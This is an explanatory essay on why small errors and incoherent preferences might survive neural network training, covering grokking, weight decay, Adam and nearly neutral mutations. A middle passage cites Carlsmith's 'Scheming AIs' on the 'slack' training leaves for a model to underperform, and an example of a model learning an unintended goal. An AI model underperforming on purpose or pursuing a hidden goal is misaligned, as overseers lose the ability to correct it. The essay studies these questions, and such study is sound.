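# Network restructuring after the training loss plateaus, and what it shows about weak selection against small errors

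## Why small errors might survive training, and the objection from late change

Neural networks, the learned mathematical functions behind most current AI, can reorganise internally and change their behaviour on new inputs long after their scores on the training data have almost stopped improving. Researchers have observed this in small networks that learn arithmetic and in small language models. Some argue that training selects too weakly against small errors to remove them, much as natural selection leaves slightly harmful mutations in place. Others object that a network that reorganises so late must still be under some pressure, and that the same pressure will eventually remove the small errors too.

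### How training shapes a network

A neural network turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers, determine how it does this. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences the next. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained two tiny networks, one with about 50,000 parameters for simple regression problems and a language model with about 3 million.

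Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model, the loss on one word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training loss is the average of these losses. For the regression network, it is the average squared difference between its predictions and the correct answers.

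The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer works out how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Every parameter then moves a small step downhill:

w ← w − η∇L

Here w stands for the parameters, L for the training loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of examples, which makes the method *stochastic* gradient descent. The gradient from a batch equals the true gradient plus sampling noise, whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size (*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, 2025).

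Researchers keep some examples out of training and compute the same measure on them, which gives the test loss. A network that has merely memorised its training examples can have a training loss near zero and a dreadful test loss. This is possible because very many settings of the parameters fit the same data. A regularizer is any part of training, explicit or implicit, that favours some of those settings over others. A common explicit one, weight decay, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

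w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

The number λ sets the strength of weight decay. With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and λ = 1, each weight shrinks by a thousandth per step unless the gradient update offsets the shrinkage. This holds down the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The training loss includes no penalty for large weights, so weight decay can keep changing a network while the training loss stays constant.

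Late in training, the loss curve usually flattens into a plateau. How flat it looks depends on the scale. A fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 is a tenfold improvement, but it would be invisible on an axis that runs from 0 to 5.

### A small departure from coherent choice

The errors in this dispute are often failures to choose coherently. A system chooses coherently if it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of one consistent utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The expected value is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is not coherent, because no set of numbers can rank the outcomes that way.

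According to Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014), the stock example comes from Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes in 1955. Their Mr. S. compares three academic jobs: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at a somewhat higher salary, and an assistant professorship at an even higher salary. When two jobs are one rank apart, he prefers the higher rank because the salaries are close. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because of the salary, so his preferences are circular.

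An AI system could end up in the same position for a more ordinary reason, such as slightly overvaluing whichever option comes first in a question. If three options have nearly equal value and the system is asked "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it picks the first one each time. When the options differ a lot in value, the bias doesn't change its choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that all but one of the open-weight models in its sample favoured the first option on a menu, to varying degrees.

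How much does such a circle cost? Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the classic answer. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back. But the loss depends on somebody offering those trades in that order. *Agency and Coherence*, an online essay, makes the point that an environment of inert matter springs such traps only by accident, while other coherent agents will go looking for victims. Machine-learning models mostly train alone. There, a circle among three nearly equal options usually costs no more than the occasional choice of the slightly worse one. (Another essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem forces capable agents to maximise expected utility in the first place.)

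### Why a small deviation costs so little

Call any difference between what the network does and what would be optimal by the training objective a deviation, and write δ for its size. At the bottom of a smooth valley the slope is zero, so the loss rises at first only because the valley floor curves upwards. The steepness of that rise is the curvature, h, and close to the optimum

extra loss ≈ ½hδ².

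With h = 1, a deviation of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 and a deviation of 0.01 raises it by 0.00005. A deviation ten times smaller therefore raises the loss a hundred times less. The formula assumes that the loss is smooth and that the parameter can move either way from the optimum. At a sharp corner, the increase in loss shrinks only in proportion to δ. In some directions the curvature is zero, and a change may not raise the loss at all. Hoogland and colleagues call these directions degenerate and treat them as a key feature of neural networks.

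A choice between two options is all or nothing, so it may seem to escape the formula, but the bias towards the first option obeys it too. A system that overvalues the first option by δ goes wrong only when the second is better by less than δ. A smaller bias therefore produces fewer mistakes, and each mistake is also cheaper. If the gap g between the two options is spread evenly near zero, with density p, the average value lost per choice is

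∫₀^δ g·p dg = ½pδ².

The density of near-ties, p, takes the place of the curvature.

In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory on this arithmetic. They called behaviour near-rational when the loss from not choosing the best option is second-order, meaning that it grows with the square of the disturbance. They studied what happens when many people behave this way. *Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations* works through one case, in which some firms hire and produce more whenever demand rises. Each firm loses very little by doing so, yet swings in demand then move the output of the whole economy, which would not happen if every firm optimised exactly.

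### Nearly neutral mutations

Evolutionary biologists have a theory of what happens to harmful effects this small. In a finite population, chance partly determines which individuals leave descendants, and the resulting random change in gene frequencies is called genetic drift. Tomoko Ohta stressed that many mutations are nearly neutral, meaning that their effect on fitness is too small, relative to the size of the population, for selection to act on reliably. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* gives the test as the product of the effective population size and the mutation's effect on fitness. If the product is far above 10, selection determines whether the mutation spreads. If it is far below 1, drift does, and in between both matter. For a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in 100,000, the product is 0.1 in a population of ten thousand, where the mutation may well spread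 by chance, and 100 in a population of ten million, where selection removes it.

Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, studied a case that looks even more like training near an optimum. They simulated a trait whose fitness follows a bell curve around an optimal value, so close to the optimum, fitness falls roughly with the square of the distance from it. When mutation had no directional bias, the average trait kept wandering above and below the optimum. By their approximation, once selection is fairly strong compared with drift, the average in a population a hundred times larger wanders about a tenth as far, so more selective power reduces the remaining error but doesn't eliminate it.

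The comparison with networks has mathematical support. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that training a network by random mutations of its weights is equivalent, in the limit of very small mutations, to gradient descent with random noise added. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes stochastic gradient descent as a form of selection, but acknowledges the objection that the gradient steers the variation. Ordinary training computes a downhill direction for every parameter at every step instead of relying on random mutations, so it may well pick up differences that natural selection would miss. The biology therefore makes a threshold plausible but gives almost no help in locating it.

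### The weak-selection argument

Selection against a deviation is weak when the pressure against it is too small, relative to noise and available time, to remove it. The argument below is that selection during training is weak in this sense.

1. Near an optimum, small deviations cost very little training loss.
2. The force that training exerts on a deviation depends on what the deviation costs.
3. Below some level of cost, noise and finite training time outweigh that force.
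4. So trained systems keep small deviations, among them small incoherences of choice.

A similar view appears in the comments on *Selection for selectability*, an online essay that compares genomes with networks. In his replies there, the essayist describes slightly harmful mutations as sheltered by the noise of selection, and he expects something similar in deep learning.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about noise and time. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* supports part of that claim, that random movement dominates the updates when the noise is large relative to the gradient. But engineers can change both the noise and the training time. Larger batches reduce the noise, and a longer run gives a weak but steady gradient more steps to add up. How small a deviation must be to survive therefore depends on the training setup, and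 one that survives one run might not survive a run ten times as long.

In *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) uses “slack” to mean the room that training leaves for a model to underperform. He compares training with little slack to a finance firm that fires anyone whose profits lag, and training with more slack to a firm where people can coast as long as some money comes in now and then. He tentatively guesses that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, leaves less slack than later training by reward, and that longer training on more data would reduce slack. He also warns that he cannot make the idea much more precise and that it might mislead.

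*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that there is real pressure towards coherent choice. An agent may notice that it is wasting resources and correct itself, whoever builds or selects the agent has reason to do the same, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Grace leaves open how strong this pressure is, and points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Even in the optimistic argument she reconstructs, in the version posted by AI Impacts, advanced AI becomes more coherent only until the benefits of further coherence no longer outweigh the drawbacks. People who think selection against small errors is weak would expect AI to reach that point early.

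Current language models do have inconsistencies for the argument to explain. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* puts transitivity, the absence of circles, between 0.957 and 1.000 depending on the model. More capable models tend to do better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a circle across 20 models, and *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that preferences grow more transitive with scale. Models do worse on finer tests. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), models compared outcomes arranged on ladders of seven graded steps, and on average their preferences strictly followed the right order in only 59.5% of test blocks. Not all of this inconsistency is random, since the tests in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) rule out a single underlying ranking with independent noise.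 But a trend across finished models doesn't show why a given inconsistency remains. It may have raised the training loss too little for training to remove it, or the training data may never have exposed it.

### The objection from late change

The reply starts from what networks do on a plateau.

1. Networks restructure after their training loss has become flat.
2. So training still exerts force there.
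3. So, given time, training will also remove small deviations.

There is good evidence that networks keep restructuring after the loss plateaus. Hoogland and colleagues tracked two networks with the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a solution is, and divided training into stages at the points where it levelled off. Most of the stages coincided with changes in internal structure or behaviour. *Stagewise development in neural networks* describes similar work and calls many such stages "hidden" from the loss. The best-known case of late change is grokking, a jump in performance on unseen inputs long after the network has fitted its training data.

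The inferences are harder to draw, because noise alone can move a network through a region where the loss is flat. Change during a plateau therefore does not by itself show that the network is under steady pressure. Even if there is such pressure, what it acts on still matters, because late restructuring can be interpreted in two quite different ways.

One interpretation of late change is purging, in which training removes a deviation because it raises the training loss, even if by too little to show on the usual graph. If late change is mostly purging, it is direct evidence against weak selection, at least for deviations of that size.

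On the other reading, the late restructuring is simplification, in which a regularizer moves the network from one solution to another with about the same training loss. If two solutions both have a training loss of 0.001 but parameter norms of 50 and 30, weight decay favours the one with the smaller norm, whether or not either contains an error. Behaviour on unseen inputs may change completely as a result. Simplification would remove a circular preference only if the network without it were also simpler, which isn't guaranteed. A regularizer could just as well preserve a circular preference or introduce one.

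An example from Carlsmith shows why the difference between purging and simplification matters. A model is rewarded for collecting gold coins in a world where coins are the only gold things. A model that wants coins and a model that wants anything gold earn exactly the same reward, however strong the selection pressure. Purging depends on a difference in reward, so it cannot separate them. Simplification might, but it could favor either one.

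A flat loss curve followed by new behaviour is consistent with both purging and simplification. To tell them apart, experimenters can plot the training loss on a logarithmic scale, since purging requires the loss to fall as the old behaviour disappears and simplification does not. They can also switch off weight decay and see whether the change still happens, though other regularizers may still have an effect. Finally, they can check whether the old behaviour was ever an error on the training data.

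## What can still move a network when its training loss is flat

Purging and simplification both require the parameters to keep moving after the loss curve has flattened. What can move them depends on how flat the curve is. A stretch of training steps is a plateau at tolerance ε if its highest and lowest training losses differ by less than ε. When loss is plotted on an axis from 0 to 5, ε = 0.01 roughly matches what people mean by flat. A stretch that is a plateau at that tolerance may not be one at ε = 0.00001.

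### Accuracy, loss and gradient on a plateau

A network's training loss can plateau at any training accuracy. Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which the network gives the right answer its highest probability. With two possible answers, the network is correct if it gives the right one a probability of 0.51, though its loss on that example is still 0.67. Raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01 and leaves the accuracy unchanged. So a network can reach 100% training accuracy well before its loss flattens. Its loss can also plateau while most of its answers are wrong.

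A plateau also doesn't imply zero loss. Language models and most classifiers use a log-probability loss called cross-entropy. These networks compute the probabilities by exponentiating a score for each answer and dividing by the total. No finite scores give any answer a probability of exactly 1, so the loss never reaches zero. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) correct a common description of grokking as generalisation after the network reaches zero loss. They note that once every training answer is right, the easiest way to lower the loss further is to scale up the scores.

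With two possible answers, if the right one scores z higher than the other, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), or roughly e^(−z) when z is large. Raising z from 5 to 10 reduces the loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045, a factor of about 150, but this would not show on the usual graph. Squared error, by contrast, is exactly zero once a network predicts every training target exactly.

The gradient can also be nonzero while the loss looks flat. A small step downhill with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the gradient. With η = 0.001 and a gradient of length 0.01, each step lowers the loss by about one ten-millionth. Over 10,000 steps the loss falls by only about 0.001, while the parameters may move a distance of 0.1.

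The parameters can still move on a plateau because some loss gradient remains, because a regularizer such as weight decay shifts them, or because random batches add noise. Purging depends on the remaining gradient, while simplification depends on the regularizer.

### How fast a small deviation shrinks

Take a single parameter at a distance δ from its best value, in a valley with curvature h. The extra loss, ½hδ², is tiny when δ is small. But gradient descent follows the slope, which is hδ, so each step multiplies δ by 1 − ηh. After t steps, without noise or weight decay,

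δ(t) ≈ δ(0) · exp(−ηht)

δ shrinks by the same fraction at each step, whatever its size. Shrinking it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 2.3/(ηh) steps, and so does shrinking it from 0.01 to 0.001, though the second reduction lowers the loss by only a hundredth as much.

This is a problem for the simple form of the weak-selection argument. The force on a smaller deviation is weaker, but the deviation also needs less correction, so being small is not enough to make it persist. Selection is weak only if the curvature is low, the noise is large, the training is short, the arithmetic is coarse, or the training data lack the cases in which the deviation matters.

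A deviation can last a very long time when curvature is low. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a curvature h of 1, plain gradient descent shrinks a deviation to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. With h = 0.0001, the same reduction takes ten million steps. A run of 40,000 steps, the length that Nanda and colleagues used, would remove about 0.4% of the deviation. Raising the learning rate speeds this up only to a point, because plain gradient descent becomes unstable once ηh exceeds 2 in the steepest direction.

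A deviation can have low curvature because it affects the loss on few training examples. The training loss is an average, so a deviation with a curvature of 1 on one example in 10,000 and zero on the rest has a curvature of 0.0001 in the average. For example, suppose the density of near-ties is 1 and one training example in 10,000 contains a choice from a menu. Then h for the bias towards the first option is 0.0001. If no training example contains such a choice, h is zero and the loss gradient has no effect on the bias.

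Weight decay, by contrast, takes the same time in every direction. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, it would by itself shrink any weight to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps, whatever the curvature. If the loss alone would put a weight at w*, the loss and weight decay together put it at

w = w* · h/(h + λ)

With h = 0.0001 and λ = 1, the weight ends up at about a ten-thousandth of its best value, w*. Weight decay creates and maintains a deviation from w* unless w* is zero, in which case it removes a deviation ten thousand times faster than the loss would.

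Noise limits how small a deviation can get, however long the training. Suppose every gradient includes independent noise with standard deviation σ. The deviation then stops shrinking and wanders over a typical distance of σ√(η/2h). With η = 0.001 and σ = 1, that distance is 0.02 for h = 1 and 2.2 for h = 0.0001. Larger batches or a smaller learning rate reduce it. Noise can also act as a regularizer by pushing a network steadily in one direction. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) cites work by Li and colleagues on how noise makes a network drift among zero-loss solutions. It also cites a proof by Vivien and colleagues that in one simple kind of network this drift leads to sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero.

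Rounding also limits how small a weight update can be. The common 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. At η = 0.001, a gradient below 0.00001 therefore has no effect on such a weight under plain gradient descent. When Nanda and colleagues lowered the precision of their loss calculations, many gradients rounded to zero.

Cross-entropy doesn't quite fit the valley model, because it keeps falling as the lead z grows and never reaches a minimum. If z is itself the parameter, the slope is about e^(−z), and the loss falls roughly as 1/(ηt). Each tenfold reduction then takes about ten times as long as the one before.

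*Grokking as Structural Inference* (Hidajat, Stoll and An, 2026) proves a related limit for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers determine which earlier symbols the later layers use. The loss gradient on an attention score is at most proportional to the square root of the loss, with a factor that depends on how sharply the later layers respond to their input. If that factor stays the same, the limit on the gradient at a loss of 0.000001 is a thousandth of the limit at a loss of 1. Once the later layers have memorised the training answers, training therefore barely corrects even a badly wrong attention pattern.

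### Adam and small gradients

All this assumes plain gradient descent, but most large networks train with Adam or a relative of it, which rescales the gradients. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then changes the parameter by

−η · m/(√v + c)

where c is a very small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient holds steady at g, then m equals g and √v equals the size of g, so the step is about η whether g is 1 or 0.0001. If the gradient is a small steady signal g under much larger noise σ, then √v is about σ and the average step is about ηg/σ. A signal of 0.001 under noise of 0.1 moves the parameter at 1% of full speed. Multiplying both by ten changes nothing. So under Adam the ratio of signal to noise matters more than the size of the gradient.

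Adam can weaken the protection that low curvature gives. Under plain gradient descent, a deviation with h = 0.0001 shrinks ten thousand times more slowly than one with h = 1. Under Adam, both can shrink at a similar speed if there is little noise. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so their gradients had no sampling noise. They also used AdamW, a version of Adam that does not rescale weight decay. With their settings of η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay takes 0.001 off a weight of 1 at each step, and a steady loss gradient can push back by about as much, however small the gradient is.

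Adam rescales the gradient of each parameter separately, but a single weight usually takes part in many computations. If a small bias and a large unrelated error both affect the same weight, Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, mainly reflects the large error, and the signal from the bias gets little or no amplification. Adam therefore helps most with deviations whose parameters aren't also affected by larger errors.

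### Three weights and one training example

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example of how a regularizer changes behaviour while the loss stays flat. A network with three weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. It has one training example, the input (1, 1, 1) with target 3, which stands for 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any three weights that add up to 3 fit it perfectly, so the solutions with zero loss form a plane.

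Suppose the weights are (3, 0, 0). The training loss and its gradient are both exactly zero, but the network predicts 0 for the new input (0, 1, 0), when the correct sum is 1.

Suppose training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a thousandth at each step. The first shrinkage gives (2.997, 0, 0), and the prediction for the training input falls short by 0.003. Since all three inputs are 1, gradient descent on the loss raises all three weights equally, and adding 0.001 to each makes up the shortfall. The weights are now (2.998, 0.001, 0.001), which fit the example just as well as the original weights and have a slightly smaller norm. Repeating this many times moves the weights along the plane to about (1, 1, 1), the point on it with the smallest norm.

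In real training the shrinking and the correction happen together, and the correction is never quite complete. Write the loss as ½(error)² and the penalty as (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the norm. The weights stop moving when the pull of weight decay, λw, equals the pull of the loss, 3 − 3w, so each settles at 3/(3 + λ). With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, plain gradient descent goes like this:

| Steps | Weights | Norm | Prediction for (1, 1, 1) | Prediction for (0, 1, 0) |
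|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1.73, 0.63, 0.63 | 1.95 | 2.99 | 0.63 |
| 300,000 | 1.10, 0.95, 0.95 | 1.73 | 2.99 | 0.95 |
| In the limit | 0.997, 0.997, 0.997 | 1.73 | 2.99 | 0.997 |

The training loss rises from zero to 0.00005 in the first few thousand steps and stays there, while the prediction for the new input goes from badly wrong to nearly right. The network simplifies without any purging. Weight decay even leaves a permanent error of 0.01 on the training example, which the loss gradient alone would remove within a few thousand steps.

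The outcome depends on the kind of regularizer. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, is 3 for both (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so it doesn't push the network from one to the other. The training example doesn't either, since it fits the rule "three times the first number" as well as it fits addition. Weight decay leads to addition here only because addition has the smaller L2 norm.

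Musat also trained a two-weight version on 1 + 1 = 2, starting from (−1, 1). Both weights first rose by about one, to (0, 2), which fits the example. They then drifted to about (1, 1). The training loss was very low after about ten steps, but the loss on new sums took a few hundred steps to fall that far. Weaker weight decay kept the network closer to a perfect fit and made it slower to generalise.

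*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that larger linear models behave the same way. Gradient descent quickly sets the part of the weights that the training data determine. Weight decay slowly shrinks the rest, which affects the model's outputs only on new inputs.

### When training minimises the norm

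For networks in general, Musat argues that once a network has fitted its data, it moves in whichever direction lowers its norm fastest while staying within the set of zero-loss solutions. Training in infinitely small steps never increases the sum of the loss and the weight decay penalty, so a network that starts at zero loss can't reach a loss above its initial penalty. That penalty is proportional to the weight decay strength λ, and a small enough λ therefore keeps the loss as close to zero as one likes. Near the zero-loss set, the loss gradient points almost straight back at the set. It keeps the network close to the set but hardly affects movement along it, so weight decay determines the direction of that movement.

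The proof covers squared error, but not cross-entropy, and applies in the limit of very small learning rates and weight decay. The network must be smooth, be able to fit the data perfectly, and have at least as many parameters as there are target numbers to fit.

Musat also simulated the process on modular addition, with sums that wrap round at 37 as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock. The simulation moved the first layer of a two-layer network by the norm-minimising rule and assumed at every step that the second layer fitted the training data perfectly. Accuracy on new sums was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000. The training loss was zero throughout, so the improvement could not have come from removing remaining training errors. This is strong evidence that simplification can produce grokking by itself, although the simulation followed Musat's formula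 rather than ordinary training.

Boursier and colleagues proved a similar theorem. As the weight decay strength λ goes to zero, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay, until the loss stops falling. Around time 1/λ, it starts to drift along the set of solutions it has reached, reducing the norm of the weights. In one experiment, they trained a model to fill in a 20-by-20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The model fit the known entries by time 1, its predictions for the hidden ones began to improve around time 100, and by about time 10,000 it had recovered the true table. They stress that the theorem concerns the norm and doesn't by itself guarantee better results on new data.

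Their conditions leave out much of what matters for weak selection. They require the weights to stay bounded when there is no weight decay, which excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, since those weights grow without limit. They also require every curvature on the solution set to be either exactly zero or above some fixed positive number. As the weight decay strength λ goes to zero, it drops below that number, so training minimizes the loss along every direction that affects it before weight decay has much influence. In a real run, λ may be far larger than the curvature of the shallowest directions, and small errors could persist in those directions.

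Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied classification as well as regression in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They used smooth networks in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. They scaled up the initial weights by a large factor α and trained with small weight decay. At first the weights shrink roughly as αe^(−λt) and barely change direction, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. This behaviour changes sharply around time (1/λ) log α, when the weights have lost their extra scale. Scaling the initial weights up by another factor of 100 delays the change by only 4.6/λ. The network then approaches a solution that meets the standard first-order conditions for the smallest norm in regression, or for the widest margin between the classes in classification.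 Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that the solution is the best overall.

### Three tests for purging and simplification

A fall in the training loss on a logarithmic scale can come from the network simplifying, so it doesn't prove purging. Nanda and colleagues explain that under weight decay, cross-entropy settles where the benefit of larger scores balances the penalty on larger weights. A solution that needs smaller weights for the same loss should therefore settle at a slightly lower loss. Intervening in training gives better evidence, and the three-weight network shows what to expect from three interventions.

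Suppose we switch off the regularizer, weight decay, at step 100,000, when the weights are (1.73, 0.63, 0.63). The loss gradient then removes the error of 0.01 on the training input within a few thousand steps, which is purging. The prediction for (0, 1, 0) stays at about 0.63 indefinitely, because only weight decay was changing it.

Varying the regularizer's strength gives more information than switching it off. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) proved that for a broad class of weak regularizers, the late phase lasts for a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), where λ is the regularizer's strength. Halving λ should therefore double the length of that phase. How long purging takes depends instead on the curvature h.

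If switching off weight decay stops the change, weight decay was necessary, but it may not have been the only cause. According to Hidajat and colleagues, the network can learn the right attention pattern only after weight decay has weakened the memorised solution. In that case, switching off weight decay would prevent the change even if the loss gradient made the final correction.

The loss gradient opposes any error that raises the training loss, whichever regularizer is used. But changing the regularizer should change which solution the network reaches when several fit equally well, as it does for L1 and weight decay in the three-weight network. Notsawo and colleagues found the opposite preference when they tried to recover a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, from a limited set of measurements. An L1 penalty recovered the list after a delay, and weight decay alone could not.

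*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this. Its linear models have far more weights than training examples, the data contain no noise, and most of the true weights are zero. The penalty blends L1 with a penalty on the largest weight, and a number κ sets the blend. As the problem grows, the model recovers the true weights if κ is below 1, but does no better than setting every weight to zero if κ is above 1. The training error goes to zero in both cases, so a graph of it would not show the difference.

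A negative result is harder to interpret, because a penalty may also stop a network from learning the better solution. On modular addition, an L1 penalty produced grokking in the simple network of Notsawo and colleagues but not in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

**The regularizer can favour the wrong solution.** If the true rule in the three-weight example were "three times the first number", the training example and the course of training would stay the same. But (3, 0, 0) would then be right for every input, and weight decay would move the prediction for (0, 1, 0) from the correct 0 to about 1.

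Lyu and colleagues showed that further training can raise or lower a simple classifier's test accuracy, depending on the data. When only 3 of 100,000 input features determined the label, the classifier fitted its training data early, and its test accuracy rose to 100% much later. They then generated data in which a wide gap separated the classes along a random direction, which suited the early solution better than the late one. On this data, test accuracy reached 100% early, then fell with further training to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing. They call this "misgrokking". The classifier had already fitted its training set before the fall, so the later change was not a correction of errors on that set.

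Experimenters can also add the disputed case to the training data. If one training example in 10,000 is (0, 1, 0) with target 1, a wrong answer there raises the training loss. Without weight decay, plain gradient descent at η = 0.001 would need about 15 million steps to cut that error to 37% of its initial size. With weight decay at λ = 0.01, it needs only 100,000, because weight decay already pulls the prediction towards 1. If the target is 0 instead, the loss gradient pulls the prediction towards 0, but weight decay pulls it towards 1 about 150 times more strongly, so it settles at about 0.99. This error adds only about 0.00005 to the average training loss, and further training with these settings will not remove it.

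## Grokking in modular addition, step by step

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables such as the addition table modulo 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn what a symbol meant only from the equations that contained it. They trained the network on part of the table and tested it on the rest, and they compare filling in the missing entries to solving a Sudoku.

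Their most dramatic run was on division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. On the other half, the network showed very little sign of learning for the first 100,000 steps, and its accuracy came close to perfect only after nearly a million. They called this grokking. The loss on unseen equations rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell. That run used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking. In their other experiments, though, weight decay more than halved the data the networks needed compared with most other methods.

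The delay increases steeply as the amount of training data falls. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the table used for training, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, a network trained on 25% of the table needs five to eight times as long as one trained on 30%. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even networks trained on 95% of the table only memorised their training data and did not generalise within the training budget.

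### A transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues studied the internals of a grokking network to find out what it computes. Their transformer receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give their sum modulo 113, so the answer for 70 and 50 is 120 − 113 = 7. It has one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 neurons, and represents each number as a list of 128 values.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the other 8,939 or so for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Each epoch was a single AdamW step with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.

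Memorising takes very little of that time. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* reports a rerun with the same number of pairs and epochs, in which training accuracy passed 99% by epoch 136. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) plots the saved losses of a run with this setup. The training loss fell below 0.000001 in just over 1,000 epochs, while the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly. The test loss began to drop sharply shortly before epoch 10,000 and fell below 0.000001 at around epoch 14,000.

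### Addition by rotation

The algorithm in the final network treats numbers as rotations. On a clock face, for example, the modulus is 12 and each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240. Together they make 450 degrees, a full circle plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3. This matches ordinary addition, since 7 + 8 = 15, which is 3 modulo 12.

A network can do this with multiplication and addition if it stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle. Two school identities combine the angles A and B:

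cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 7 the cosine and sine are −0.87 and −0.5, and for 8 they are −0.5 and −0.87. The identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so the combined angle is 90 degrees. The network then scores each candidate answer by computing cos(A + B − C), where C is the candidate's angle. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

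With a single clock, the right answer barely wins, because its neighbours score 0.87. A second clock that turns five times as fast, 150 degrees per hour, separates them:

| Candidate for 7 + 8 | Slow clock | Fast clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

No other candidate totals more than 1, so the lead has grown from 0.13 to 1.

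The network of Nanda and colleagues uses five such clocks. On clock k, the number n sits at k × n × 360/113 degrees. The five values of k, which they call the key frequencies, are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the clock with k = 14, eight units make almost exactly a full circle, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but the same answer scores −0.99 on the clock with k = 35.

Several checks support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a single key frequency. When the researchers removed from the neurons' output the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that comes from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

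Nothing in the task favours these five frequencies, and which ones a run settles on depends partly on chance. Four more runs from other random starting weights each settled on three or four, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one run and 40, 44 and 53 in another. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler two-layer network and describe the choice as a lottery. The frequencies within each neuron compete as they grow, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the two layers wins. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found a generalised version of the algorithm in networks that combine permutations. The circuits that formed, and the order in which they formed, also varied from run to run.

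### Two measures of hidden progress

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could go back through the run and measure the rotation circuit separately from the memorised answers. They used a Fourier transform to rewrite the network's scores over all pairs as a sum of waves, then deleted some of the waves.

**Restricted loss** is the loss when only a constant and the waves that encode a + b at the key frequencies remain. It isolates the general circuit, so a low value means that circuit can already do the sums by itself.

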